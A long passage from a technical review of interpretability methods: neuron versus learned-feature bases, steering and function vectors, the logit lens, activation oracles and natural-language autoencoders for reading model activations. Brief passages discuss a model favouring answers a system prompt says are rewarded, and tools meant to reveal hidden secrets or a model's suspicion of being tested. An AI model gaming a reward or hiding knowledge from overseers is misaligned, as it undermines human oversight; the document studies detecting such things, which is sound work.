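The residual stream has no such function, yet some of its entries are much larger than others. Caples describes earlier experiments at Anthropic that ruled out several explanations and left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately, so its behaviour depends on the axes even when the architecture's does not.

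### The case against neurons

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most excited individual units in image networks and did the same for random directions. The images for random directions looked just as coherent, which suggested that the units had no special status. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested this more carefully by counting the units in an image network that matched labelled concepts before and after a random rotation of the representation. The rotation preserved the information but greatly reduced the number of matches. So the units were more interpretable than random directions, although people hadn't been able to tell by looking at the top images.

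Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion in text with BERT, where annotators saw patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. Neurons did even worse in later studies. As Cammarata recounts, the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 Anthropic study. An automated project at OpenAI that year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

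*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes different reasons why a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. In a network with two neurons, suppose one concept produces the activations (1, 1) and another produces (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both concepts, but their directions are perpendicular, so a rotation could give each concept its own axis. In superposition, no rotation can do this for every concept because there are more concepts than dimensions.

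*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides evidence that other axes can be better than neurons. In AlexNet, principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues' rotation test, since neurons can be better than random axes and still worse than axes chosen using data.

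### Back to neurons in 2026

Several groups have recently argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on its inputs did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

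They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether different layers use the same coordinates. If the axes rotated between layers, a vector that meant "Paris" in one layer might mean "Rome" in another. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they describe as an approximately fixed basis.

This is compatible with the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured. The covariance of hidden states can change because the model writes different things at different depths, even if the coordinates stay the same. Moving an output to a later layer is also a fairly easy test, since the residual stream carries it there anyway. An earlier layer is a harder test, because the layers in between don't normally receive that output.

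Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They grouped the situations in which a neuron matters by which neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. They included random directions as baselines, which are necessary for any such claim after the BERT result.

The baseline matters especially for their tests of neuron descriptions. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But it only had to tell these passages from random text, and a direction with only a loose theme might do well on that. In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron token by token. Putting the simulated activations back into the network repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron, though the simulations covered only strong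 activations.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Like his figures for InceptionV1, these depend heavily on what counts as one thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes the same point about the whole debate. A unit might respond to a coherent set of inputs, fit a short description or play one causal role, and it can pass one of these tests while failing another. For example, the John neuron's output looks coherent even though its inputs look unrelated.

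The number of neurons involved is a further problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other dense families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Even if every neuron had a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions for a single token. Most analyses need far fewer neurons because they cover one behaviour. For example, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for verb agreement.

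### What learned features still offer

That verb agreement result depends on how one chooses the neurons. With an older method for estimating each component's importance, SAE features gave somewhat smaller sets than neurons. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a method that modifies gradients in much the same way as the R-lens. They also list drawbacks of learned features. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so part of the computation ends up in an uninterpretable error term. It may also split one concept into several features, and it must be retrained as the model changes. However, verb agreement is a simple task with templated sentences, where one wouldn't expect learned features to have their greatest advantage.

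Training does help in some applications. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can weight and combine many neurons, so it can find a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

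The best argument for learned features is that neurons exist only inside MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to store more concepts than it has dimensions, because the need for compression is much greater there. She doesn't expect this of MLP neurons, partly because interference between concepts would create too much noise if superposition were everywhere. If she is right, neurons may be good units for describing what an MLP computes, but reading the residual stream still requires another source of directions.

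An SAE can provide these without depending on how the stream is rotated. Its nonlinear function acts on its own units, not on the entries of the stream, so training it on rotated activations can give the same features, rotated. Stretching the stream can change the features, because an SAE learns by minimizing squared error. Doubling one entry makes mistakes there count four times as much, so the SAE may use more of its features for whatever that entry contains.

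## Can a steering vector be read from the words it projects to?

Researchers can also get directions in the residual stream without training an autoencoder, by comparing two sets of prompts. To get a direction for naming capital cities, they run a model on prompts with a few worked examples ("France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:") and on prompts with only the last country. They average the hidden states at the final token within each set and subtract:

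$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{without}}\big].$$

They then add $\alpha v_\ell$ to the state at layer $\ell$ on a new prompt, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If this works, the model names the capital without seeing any examples. A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model carry out a task.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from the outputs of attention heads. They gave models examples with shuffled answers, which hid the task, then restored one head's normal average output at a time to see which heads brought back the right answers. In the open model GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten best heads. Adding the sum to prompts without examples raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context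 Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a whole hidden state instead of a difference and substituted it for the state in a new prompt. This kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples.

A steering vector that makes a model name capitals can't contain the answer to a particular question, however it was made, because the same vector has to produce "Lima" after Peru and "Cairo" after Egypt. At most, it can encode what kind of word the answer will be, or something that makes later layers retrieve a capital.

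### Projecting the vector or adding it

The quickest way to decode a steering vector is to apply the logit lens to it as if it were a hidden state. Slower alternatives are to add the vector to a running model and see which logits change, or to add it and read the later layers with a lens.

For a vector added just before the output, the two methods nearly agree. Let $r$ be a state's root mean square. With RMS normalization, and leaving out the learned gains, adding $v$ to the final state $h$ changes the logits by

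$$\frac{W_U v}{r(h+v)} + \left(\frac{1}{r(h+v)} - \frac{1}{r(h)}\right) W_U h.$$

The first term ranks the tokens exactly as projecting $v$ does. The second rescales the model's original logits, which makes its prediction more or less confident.

The final normalization was learned for complete states, not for differences between them. It rescales every vector to a standard length, so a tiny difference that is mostly noise gives a word list that looks as definite as one from a large difference. In models with layer normalization, such as GPT-2, the normalization also adds a learned shift that favours common tokens. This shift would cancel if the logits were computed for each state separately and then subtracted.

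A bigger problem in earlier layers is that every later block can respond to the vector, and a projection leaves out all of those responses. How much this matters varies. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used both methods on residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, the descriptions were often similar and did about equally well on the output test, but projection did worse in early layers than in late ones.

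### A vector for noticing mistakes

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a vector that is easy to read. They inserted a mistake such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 often carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in the reasoning but still gave the right final answer, including in 55–78% of cases on grade-school maths problems.

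The researchers made the vector by averaging the hidden states over the tokens of the final answer, then subtracting the average for ordinary runs from the average for runs that had recovered from a mistake. At layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, the vector's top tokens included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". At layer 57 of 64 in the largest R1 model, they included "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually".

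The vector's effects fit these words. Adding it made the models about 5 percentage points better at finding errors in worked solutions to olympiad-level problems. On problems with an inserted mistake, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

It is less clear that the vector represents noticing a mistake. It may just make the model more likely to write "Wait", which could be enough to explain the improvement. Phan and colleagues found that accuracy reliably improved when they appended "Wait" each time a model tried to stop reasoning. Adding the vector while blocking words like "Wait" would help separate the two explanations.

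Both readings also come from late layers, where a projection leaves out relatively little, but function vectors usually work best when added at much earlier layers.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made function vectors for 12 short tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses and translation into Spanish. The paper used six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight wordings, such as "The capital of Peru is" and "capital(Peru) =". Nadaf tested each wording's vector on the other seven, which gave 4,032 pairs across all tasks and models.

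Vectors that worked on the wording they came from mostly worked on other wordings too. For capitals on the Llama base model, average accuracy was 66.5% on the same wording and 63.2% on different ones. The cosine similarity between two wordings' vectors barely helped predict transfer. It explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than the task alone did. So comparing vectors by angle is not a good way to read them either.

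In Nadaf's main result, which covers 72 combinations of a task and a model, steering worked in 10 where the logit lens failed at every layer, and the lens worked in only 3 where steering failed. Steering had been expected to fail where the lens found no answer. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if, at some layer, it put the right first token in its top ten for more than 10% of examples, and steering as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. For capitals on the Llama base model, adding the vector from the best wording at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the lens never got above 5.6%.

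The imbalance between 10 and 3 depends on a scoring choice. The stated rule uses a task's average steering accuracy over its eight wordings, but the published counts match the accuracy of the best wording. Applying the stated rule to the reported figures gives a different picture:

| Result | Published count | Count under the stated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering works and the lens finds the answer | 58 | 53 |
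| Steering works but the lens fails | 10 | 9 |
| The lens finds the answer but steering fails | 3 | 8 |
| Both fail | 1 | 2 |

Three of the 8 reverse cases come from a task that flips the sentiment of a phrase, where the lens only had to distinguish positive from negative and could be right by chance. Without them, the comparison is 9 to 5. Steering without a readable answer still happens, but the reverse isn't as rare as the paper suggests.

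A more basic problem is that Nadaf measured steering accuracy with the vector added but read the lens on prompts without it. The Llama base model names the right capital only 8% of the time on such prompts, and the lens at the last layer is just the model's own next-token prediction. A low score there mostly shows that the model wasn't about to give the right answer without steering.

### Reading the model while the vector is in place

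Nadaf also ran the lens with the vector added, which is a fairer test. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the lens score for object colours rose from about 1% to 92%. For capitals on the Llama base model, the score stayed below 8%, even though steering worked. Nadaf suggests that Mistral's vectors lead to readable answers in the residual stream, while those in Llama and Gemma work by changing attention or which neurons fire.

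The Llama result is odd, though. If the steered model began its reply with the right capital 88% of the time, the lens at the last layer should find it at least that often. The scores probably disagree because they measure different things. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens had to find it as the next token. A reply such as "the city of Lima" would pass the steering test but fail the lens test. The lens may also have looked for the wrong version of a token, since many tokenizers treat "Lima" with and without a space before it as different tokens.

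In the first-letter task, the lens output was searched for a bare letter such as "A", but a reply that repeated the input word would apparently have counted as successful steering. This task accounts for three of the ten published cases. Reading the lens at the position just before the answer would settle most of these doubts and might also show whether the model families really differ.

### Do better decoders find the answer?

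Perhaps the answer was present in coordinates that the output matrix can't read. To check this, Nadaf trained a simplified tuned lens and reported that 13 of 14 gaps remained (this part of the paper counts 14 cases instead of 10). The simplified lens only rescales each entry of the state and adds a constant:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell.$$

Such a diagonal map can't mix entries, so it can't undo even the quarter turn that changed "Paris" to "Rome" in the earlier example. A full tuned lens could, but it would probably have failed here as well. The training target was the final state on prompts without the vector, and in many of these cases that state doesn't give the right answer, so a perfect translation of it wouldn't either.

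The other check was a two-layer neural network trained to predict the right answer from the hidden state, then tested on new inputs. The answer counted as found if this network outperformed a control, an identical network trained on shuffled answers, by at least 5 percentage points. This happened in five of the ten cases. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the right letter was in the network's top ten 91% of the time, against 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

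Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, but most of them are weak evidence that the information is missing:

- Three are about object colours. There are only about eight colours in the task, so a network can list them all in its top ten without using the object, and the control scored 88–99% across the six models. The test could hardly have detected colour information even if it was there.
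- One is about synonyms. The network seems to struggle when the answers are words it hasn't seen in training. On past tenses in the Mistral models it scored 0%, although the logit lens scored 100%.
- The last is first letters on the Llama base model, where the network beat its control by only 2 points.

That leaves perhaps one case out of 72 where a reasonable test found no sign of the answer. Whether the answer can be read from a state is also a different question from what the vector itself projects to.

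### Vectors that project to nonsense

Some of Nadaf's vectors steered with more than 90% accuracy but projected to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, only 0.3–3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in its task. The first-letter task was again the partial exception, since most of the top tokens on the Llama base model were single characters, though not the right ones.

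This percentage may understate how readable the vectors are, because it counts only words on the task's list of answers. A vector that projected only to plural nouns outside that list would score zero on the plural task. But fragments like "deo" are clearly not past tenses, and a person who judged the past-tense vector by its projection would wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

Nadaf presents this as a replication of Todd and colleagues, but they found readable words for most of their six main tasks. Their capital-city vector projected to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and their past-tense vector to "received" and "changed". Only their vector for translation into French projected to real nonsense. The difference may come from how the vectors were made. Todd and colleagues used heads that attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so we would expect the heads' outputs to contain words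 like those answers. By contrast, subtracting whole hidden states also picks up everything else that changes when a prompt contains examples, such as its length and format.

### An instruction or an answer?

Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode an instruction, such as "give the capital", which later layers carry out. Something like this must be true, since one vector works for many countries. It is less clear whether the vector specifies the operation or only the kind of word to produce. If it only makes city names more likely, what the model already associates with Peru might be enough to produce "Lima".

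Todd and colleagues tested whether the words a vector projects to are enough to reproduce its effect. They built new vectors that projected to the same top 100 tokens as the originals, with similar probabilities. The new antonym vector had an accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals the drop was smaller, from 83.2% to 58.1%, so much of that vector's effect may come from a push towards city names. Normalization discards a vector's length, so some of the rebuilt vectors may have failed because they had the wrong strength.

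Better evidence comes from Todd and colleagues, who found that function vectors have much less effect when added in late layers. A vector that worked by directly raising the logits of certain words should still work just before the output, so function vectors seem to need further processing by later layers.

Some vectors could also be combined. One combination started with the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the first item's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, the model gave the last item's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was shown ten examples. This fits the idea of separate instructions for choosing an item and for transforming it, but the same method worked only 6% of the time for translation into French.

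An instruction can sometimes be read from the words a vector projects to. When Hendel and colleagues projected their hidden states, the top tokens included "capital" and "cities" for the capitals task and "English" for translation from French, although none of these words appeared in the prompts. They also gave a model examples of finding the next letter and inserted the state for converting to upper case. The model converted to upper case 77% of the time.

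A more direct test would use two tasks with the same answers but different operations, such as naming a country's capital and naming the city where a landmark stands. If each task's vector only pushes towards city names, it should work for the other task too. Researchers could also add a vector while keeping the attention patterns from the unsteered run. If steering then failed, the vector would have to work by changing what the model attends to. The J-lens is also worth trying because it includes the average effect of later layers, but an effect that produces "Lima" in one prompt and "Cairo" in another may largely average out.

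### Features that detect and features that produce

SAE features raise the same problem, because people often choose them by the texts that activate them and then use them as steering vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features that passed both their input and output tests, and compared descriptions based on activating texts with descriptions based on projected tokens. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For another 23%, the tokens showed a broader concept than the texts. For the remaining 23%, the two described different aspects of the feature. For example, one feature was active on references to political events, but its tokens were about days, weeks and months.

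Descriptions based on output can also help with "dead" features, which seem never to activate. In some of the SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features were dead. The researchers wrote prompts from the tokens that these features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. The features that activated had seemed dead because the corpus lacked the right input, and for most of them a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

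In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature in two Gemma-2 models in two ways, both based on the feature's top 20 projected tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the list's highest-ranked token rose, with a small adjustment for its rank.

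Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model activated on "primary" and projected to the same word. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 projected to "hair", had an output score of 0.81, and made the model write about hair. In general, high input scores occurred in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both.

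The top tokens alone therefore don't show whether a direction means "the model has just read this word" or "the model is about to write it". Some features mix the two. One projected mainly to "contact" but made the model write "lenses", a word further down the feature's list of projected tokens.

Part of this pattern probably arises because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so a feature that detects "primary" naturally projects to "primary". Input scores would probably be low from the start in Llama-3.1-8B, where Liu and Deng found almost no readable early features. Text also rarely repeats a word immediately, so features that detect a word and then promote it would seldom help a model predict the next word.

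The output score is still useful in practice, because it takes one forward pass to compute and predicts which features will steer well. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods on which SAE features had performed poorly. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result at layer 20 of the larger model from 0.29 to 0.55, and at layer 31 from 0.39 to 0.47. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against the lower scores in the original AxBench results. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the scores for competing methods include all concepts.

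## Can a language model describe an activation in sentences?

A ranked list of tokens can contain both "dog" and "postman" without showing which one bit the other. A sentence can show this, and it can also describe things that have no token of their own, such as a suspicion that a question is a trick. Verbalizers are meant to turn an activation into such sentences. But language models also write convincing sentences when they have little information about the subject, so readers have to work out how much of a description comes from the activation and how much is the verbalizer's guess.

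### Patching an activation into a prompt

The first verbalizers needed no training. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, and Chen and colleagues introduced SelfIE, a similar method. In both, a researcher copies the hidden state at the last token of a text, then runs the same model on a second prompt with a question such as "What is the name of the city?". The researcher replaces the hidden state at one position in that prompt with the copy. The remaining blocks process the copy along with the question, and the model writes an answer. Li and colleagues treat the logit lens as a special case of this approach.

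The copy may come from a layer whose states look quite different from the state it replaces, so it isn't obvious which layer to insert it into. In the usual test of Patchscopes, researchers insert the copy at each layer in turn and count a question as answered if any of the outputs contains the right word. A 32-layer model therefore gets 32 attempts per question.

### Training a model to answer questions

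Also in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and known answers. They instructed an assistant, for example, to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. The verbalizer then learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the verbalizer received activations from a stretch of text and had to produce up to 20 tokens from just before or after it. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples.

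The researchers scale each activation and add it to the state at a placeholder token in the prompt, as with the MAEM, which writes texts to excite a direction. The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often gives wrong answers, and that it usually answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

The question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted test scores by about 10%. Their main method therefore generates explanations without a question.

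### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take an activation $h$ from one layer of the model under study and scale it to length 1. For the main tests, the researchers used a layer about two thirds of the way through.
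2. Give the verbalizer, a copy of the model, a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one special token. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
3. Give those snippets to the reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer under study. A learned affine map turns its state at the final token into a reconstruction $\hat h$.
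4. Measure the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, as in ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer's more successful descriptions more likely.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

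Always returning the average activation $\bar h$ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and summarized what a model might be "thinking about" at each cutoff. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start verbalizer helped keep the text readable.

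The method was tested on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using five tasks with known answers. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the description should reveal which. Scores improved with training for all three models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, Opus 4.6's score rose only from 83% to 86%. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing different models.

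These tasks show whether training makes descriptions more informative, but not whether activations reveal anything beyond the original text, because a language model given that text would probably do well on all of them, as the researchers acknowledge.

Editing a description provides causal evidence. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed the other words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then switched to the mouse rhyme roughly half the time.

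A second experiment makes it less likely that this vector simply promotes the word "mouse". A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced a vector that made odd numbers more common, although the edit didn't name an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt containing the same statement.

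The weaker reading seems safer, because the reconstructor will turn any text into a vector, even a false description of the original state. One could check this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If that steered the model equally well, the original success would be weak evidence that the verbalizer's descriptions are accurate.

### Does the answer come from the activation?

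Besides answering questions from reconstructed prompts, Li and colleagues compared two verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the model that saw the original text and no activations. These are the average scores on the same six tasks:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text only | 64% | 68% |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Because the text and general knowledge are enough to answer these questions, they built a test, PersonaQA, in which the verbalizer shouldn't already know the answers. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, gave it prompts about these people, and asked the verbalizer for details such as their country or favourite food. In the first of three versions, a person's details fitted their name, so a good guess would often be right. The second shuffled the details among the people, and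 the third used invented names and invented answers.

On Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. When given activations from the shuffled model, it gave answers that matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was evidently inferring them from the names. Patchscopes reached 24% for sports and 27% for board games in the shuffled version, but it makes many attempts, which makes chance matches more likely.

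To check whether the activations contained the personal details, Li and colleagues made a version of the third dataset with at most ten possible answers per question. A linear probe was right 25% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the activations contained some of the information. Both verbalizers still scored zero, even though the researchers had trained the LatentQA one on the invented biographies as well.

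Later verbalizers do better. Karvonen and colleagues made their own shuffled dataset covering 100 people. Their oracles for open models were correct about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. These oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model, so they can sometimes report facts that are absent from both the prompt and their own training, but they miss most such facts. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, which suggests that their knowledge was fragile.

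*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tests in which recovering the nearby text would not help. The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, detect when a user's preference had influenced an answer, and identify what information was missing from a logic puzzle. It scored at or barely above chance on all three. For arithmetic, it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

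*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that part of this failure comes from how researchers grade the answers. On a similar test of user influence, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it answered "No" to almost everything. But it gave "Yes" a relatively higher score when the user had influenced the answer. Ranking the cases by this score put an influenced case above an uninfluenced one 83% of the time, so the scores contained information about user influence that the oracle's answers alone didn't show.

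For autoencoders, the most direct test of extra knowledge is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The test isn't fully independent, since Mossing, one of its two authors, works at Anthropic and helped develop the method. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight activations from it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried.

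This shows that the descriptions contain something useful that Qwen doesn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the same details from the text much more accurately than Qwen did, so the text contains the clues. The verbalizer may have recovered some of the text and made the inference itself, a skill it could have learned in training. A fair comparison would be with a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of descriptions directly from the text.

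Results from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it are harder to explain away. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve such models and found the secret word in descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers were not trained on the fine-tuned models, so they couldn't have learned the word in advance, although the models' hints may have helped them infer it.

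The evidence is weaker for unspoken reasoning. One group of researchers had open models with existing autoencoders answer about 900 competition maths problems without writing out any steps, then read the description of the state just before each answer. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description for Gemma 3 27B included the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But few descriptions were this coherent. When Gemma's answer was wrong, only about 3% of the descriptions gave even a doubtful hint of the mistake. A verbalizer that recovers the problem and the likely answer could also invent the steps between them.

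### Why can a false sentence reconstruct well?

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether a sentence identifies an activation. For example, if a verbalizer mentions the same king whenever a text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that the king's name means "Korean history". The reconstruction may then be good even if the king does not appear in the text.

The same point holds for whole languages of description. Call the verbalizer $V$ and the reconstructor $R$, and let $\sigma$ be any reversible change to the text, such as exchanging "rewarded" and "penalized" everywhere. Suppose the verbalizer makes this change and the reconstructor undoes it before reading:

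$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)).$$

Descriptions that were true are now false, but the error is exactly the same, as when one layer rotates its coordinates and a later layer rotates them back. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two versions, so any preference for true sentences has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what the two models have already learned about English and from Claude's summaries in the warm start.

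Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. The reconstructor therefore relies largely on what the text means, and the models don't seem to have developed a private code. These tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, because rewording or translating a false statement leaves it false.

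Another group of researchers tested the role of the warm start on Qwen2.5-7B. They had Claude write implausible summaries, trained an autoencoder on them and compared it with a normal one. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.68 for the autoencoder trained on implausible summaries and 0.70 for the normal one. Claude judged only 0.7% of the former's claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal autoencoder, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The implausible summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the reconstruction.

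They also tried adding a sentence about destroying Carthage to every normal summary. Reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 steps. Training seems to remove text that doesn't help the reconstructor, but it may keep a false statement that does help. These results come from a small model and a reduced training set, and the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces far fewer false claims.

More training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs and found that all their test scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the scores for naming a plausible method for a maths problem and for dating a book fell. They suggest that training replaces details that have little effect on reconstruction with details that matter more for it.

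### How often are the descriptions wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these false statements confabulations. They measured them by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and check each against the input text. The text supported about 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about finer details. False claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a real collection of records that the passage didn't mention.

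The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. On average, removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Repetition was more useful, since claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to repeated claims, and confirming important findings with another method.

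This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it covers only claims about the input text. Nobody can check a claim like "the model suspects a test" against the text in the same way, and such claims are the reason to use a verbalizer. Repetition across tokens may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because nearby tokens often have similar states and the verbalizer could misread all of them in the same way.

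Sampling several answers about the same activation has a similar limitation. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept only answers on which at least 80% of the samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence and found that agreement over twenty samples was the best calibrated for free-text answers. Checking for agreement can catch a guess that changes between samples, but it might not catch an oracle that gives the same number for every arithmetic problem.

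To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge could score only claims it could verify, so it is unclear whether claims about the model's reasoning also became more accurate.

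### Sentences compared with token lists

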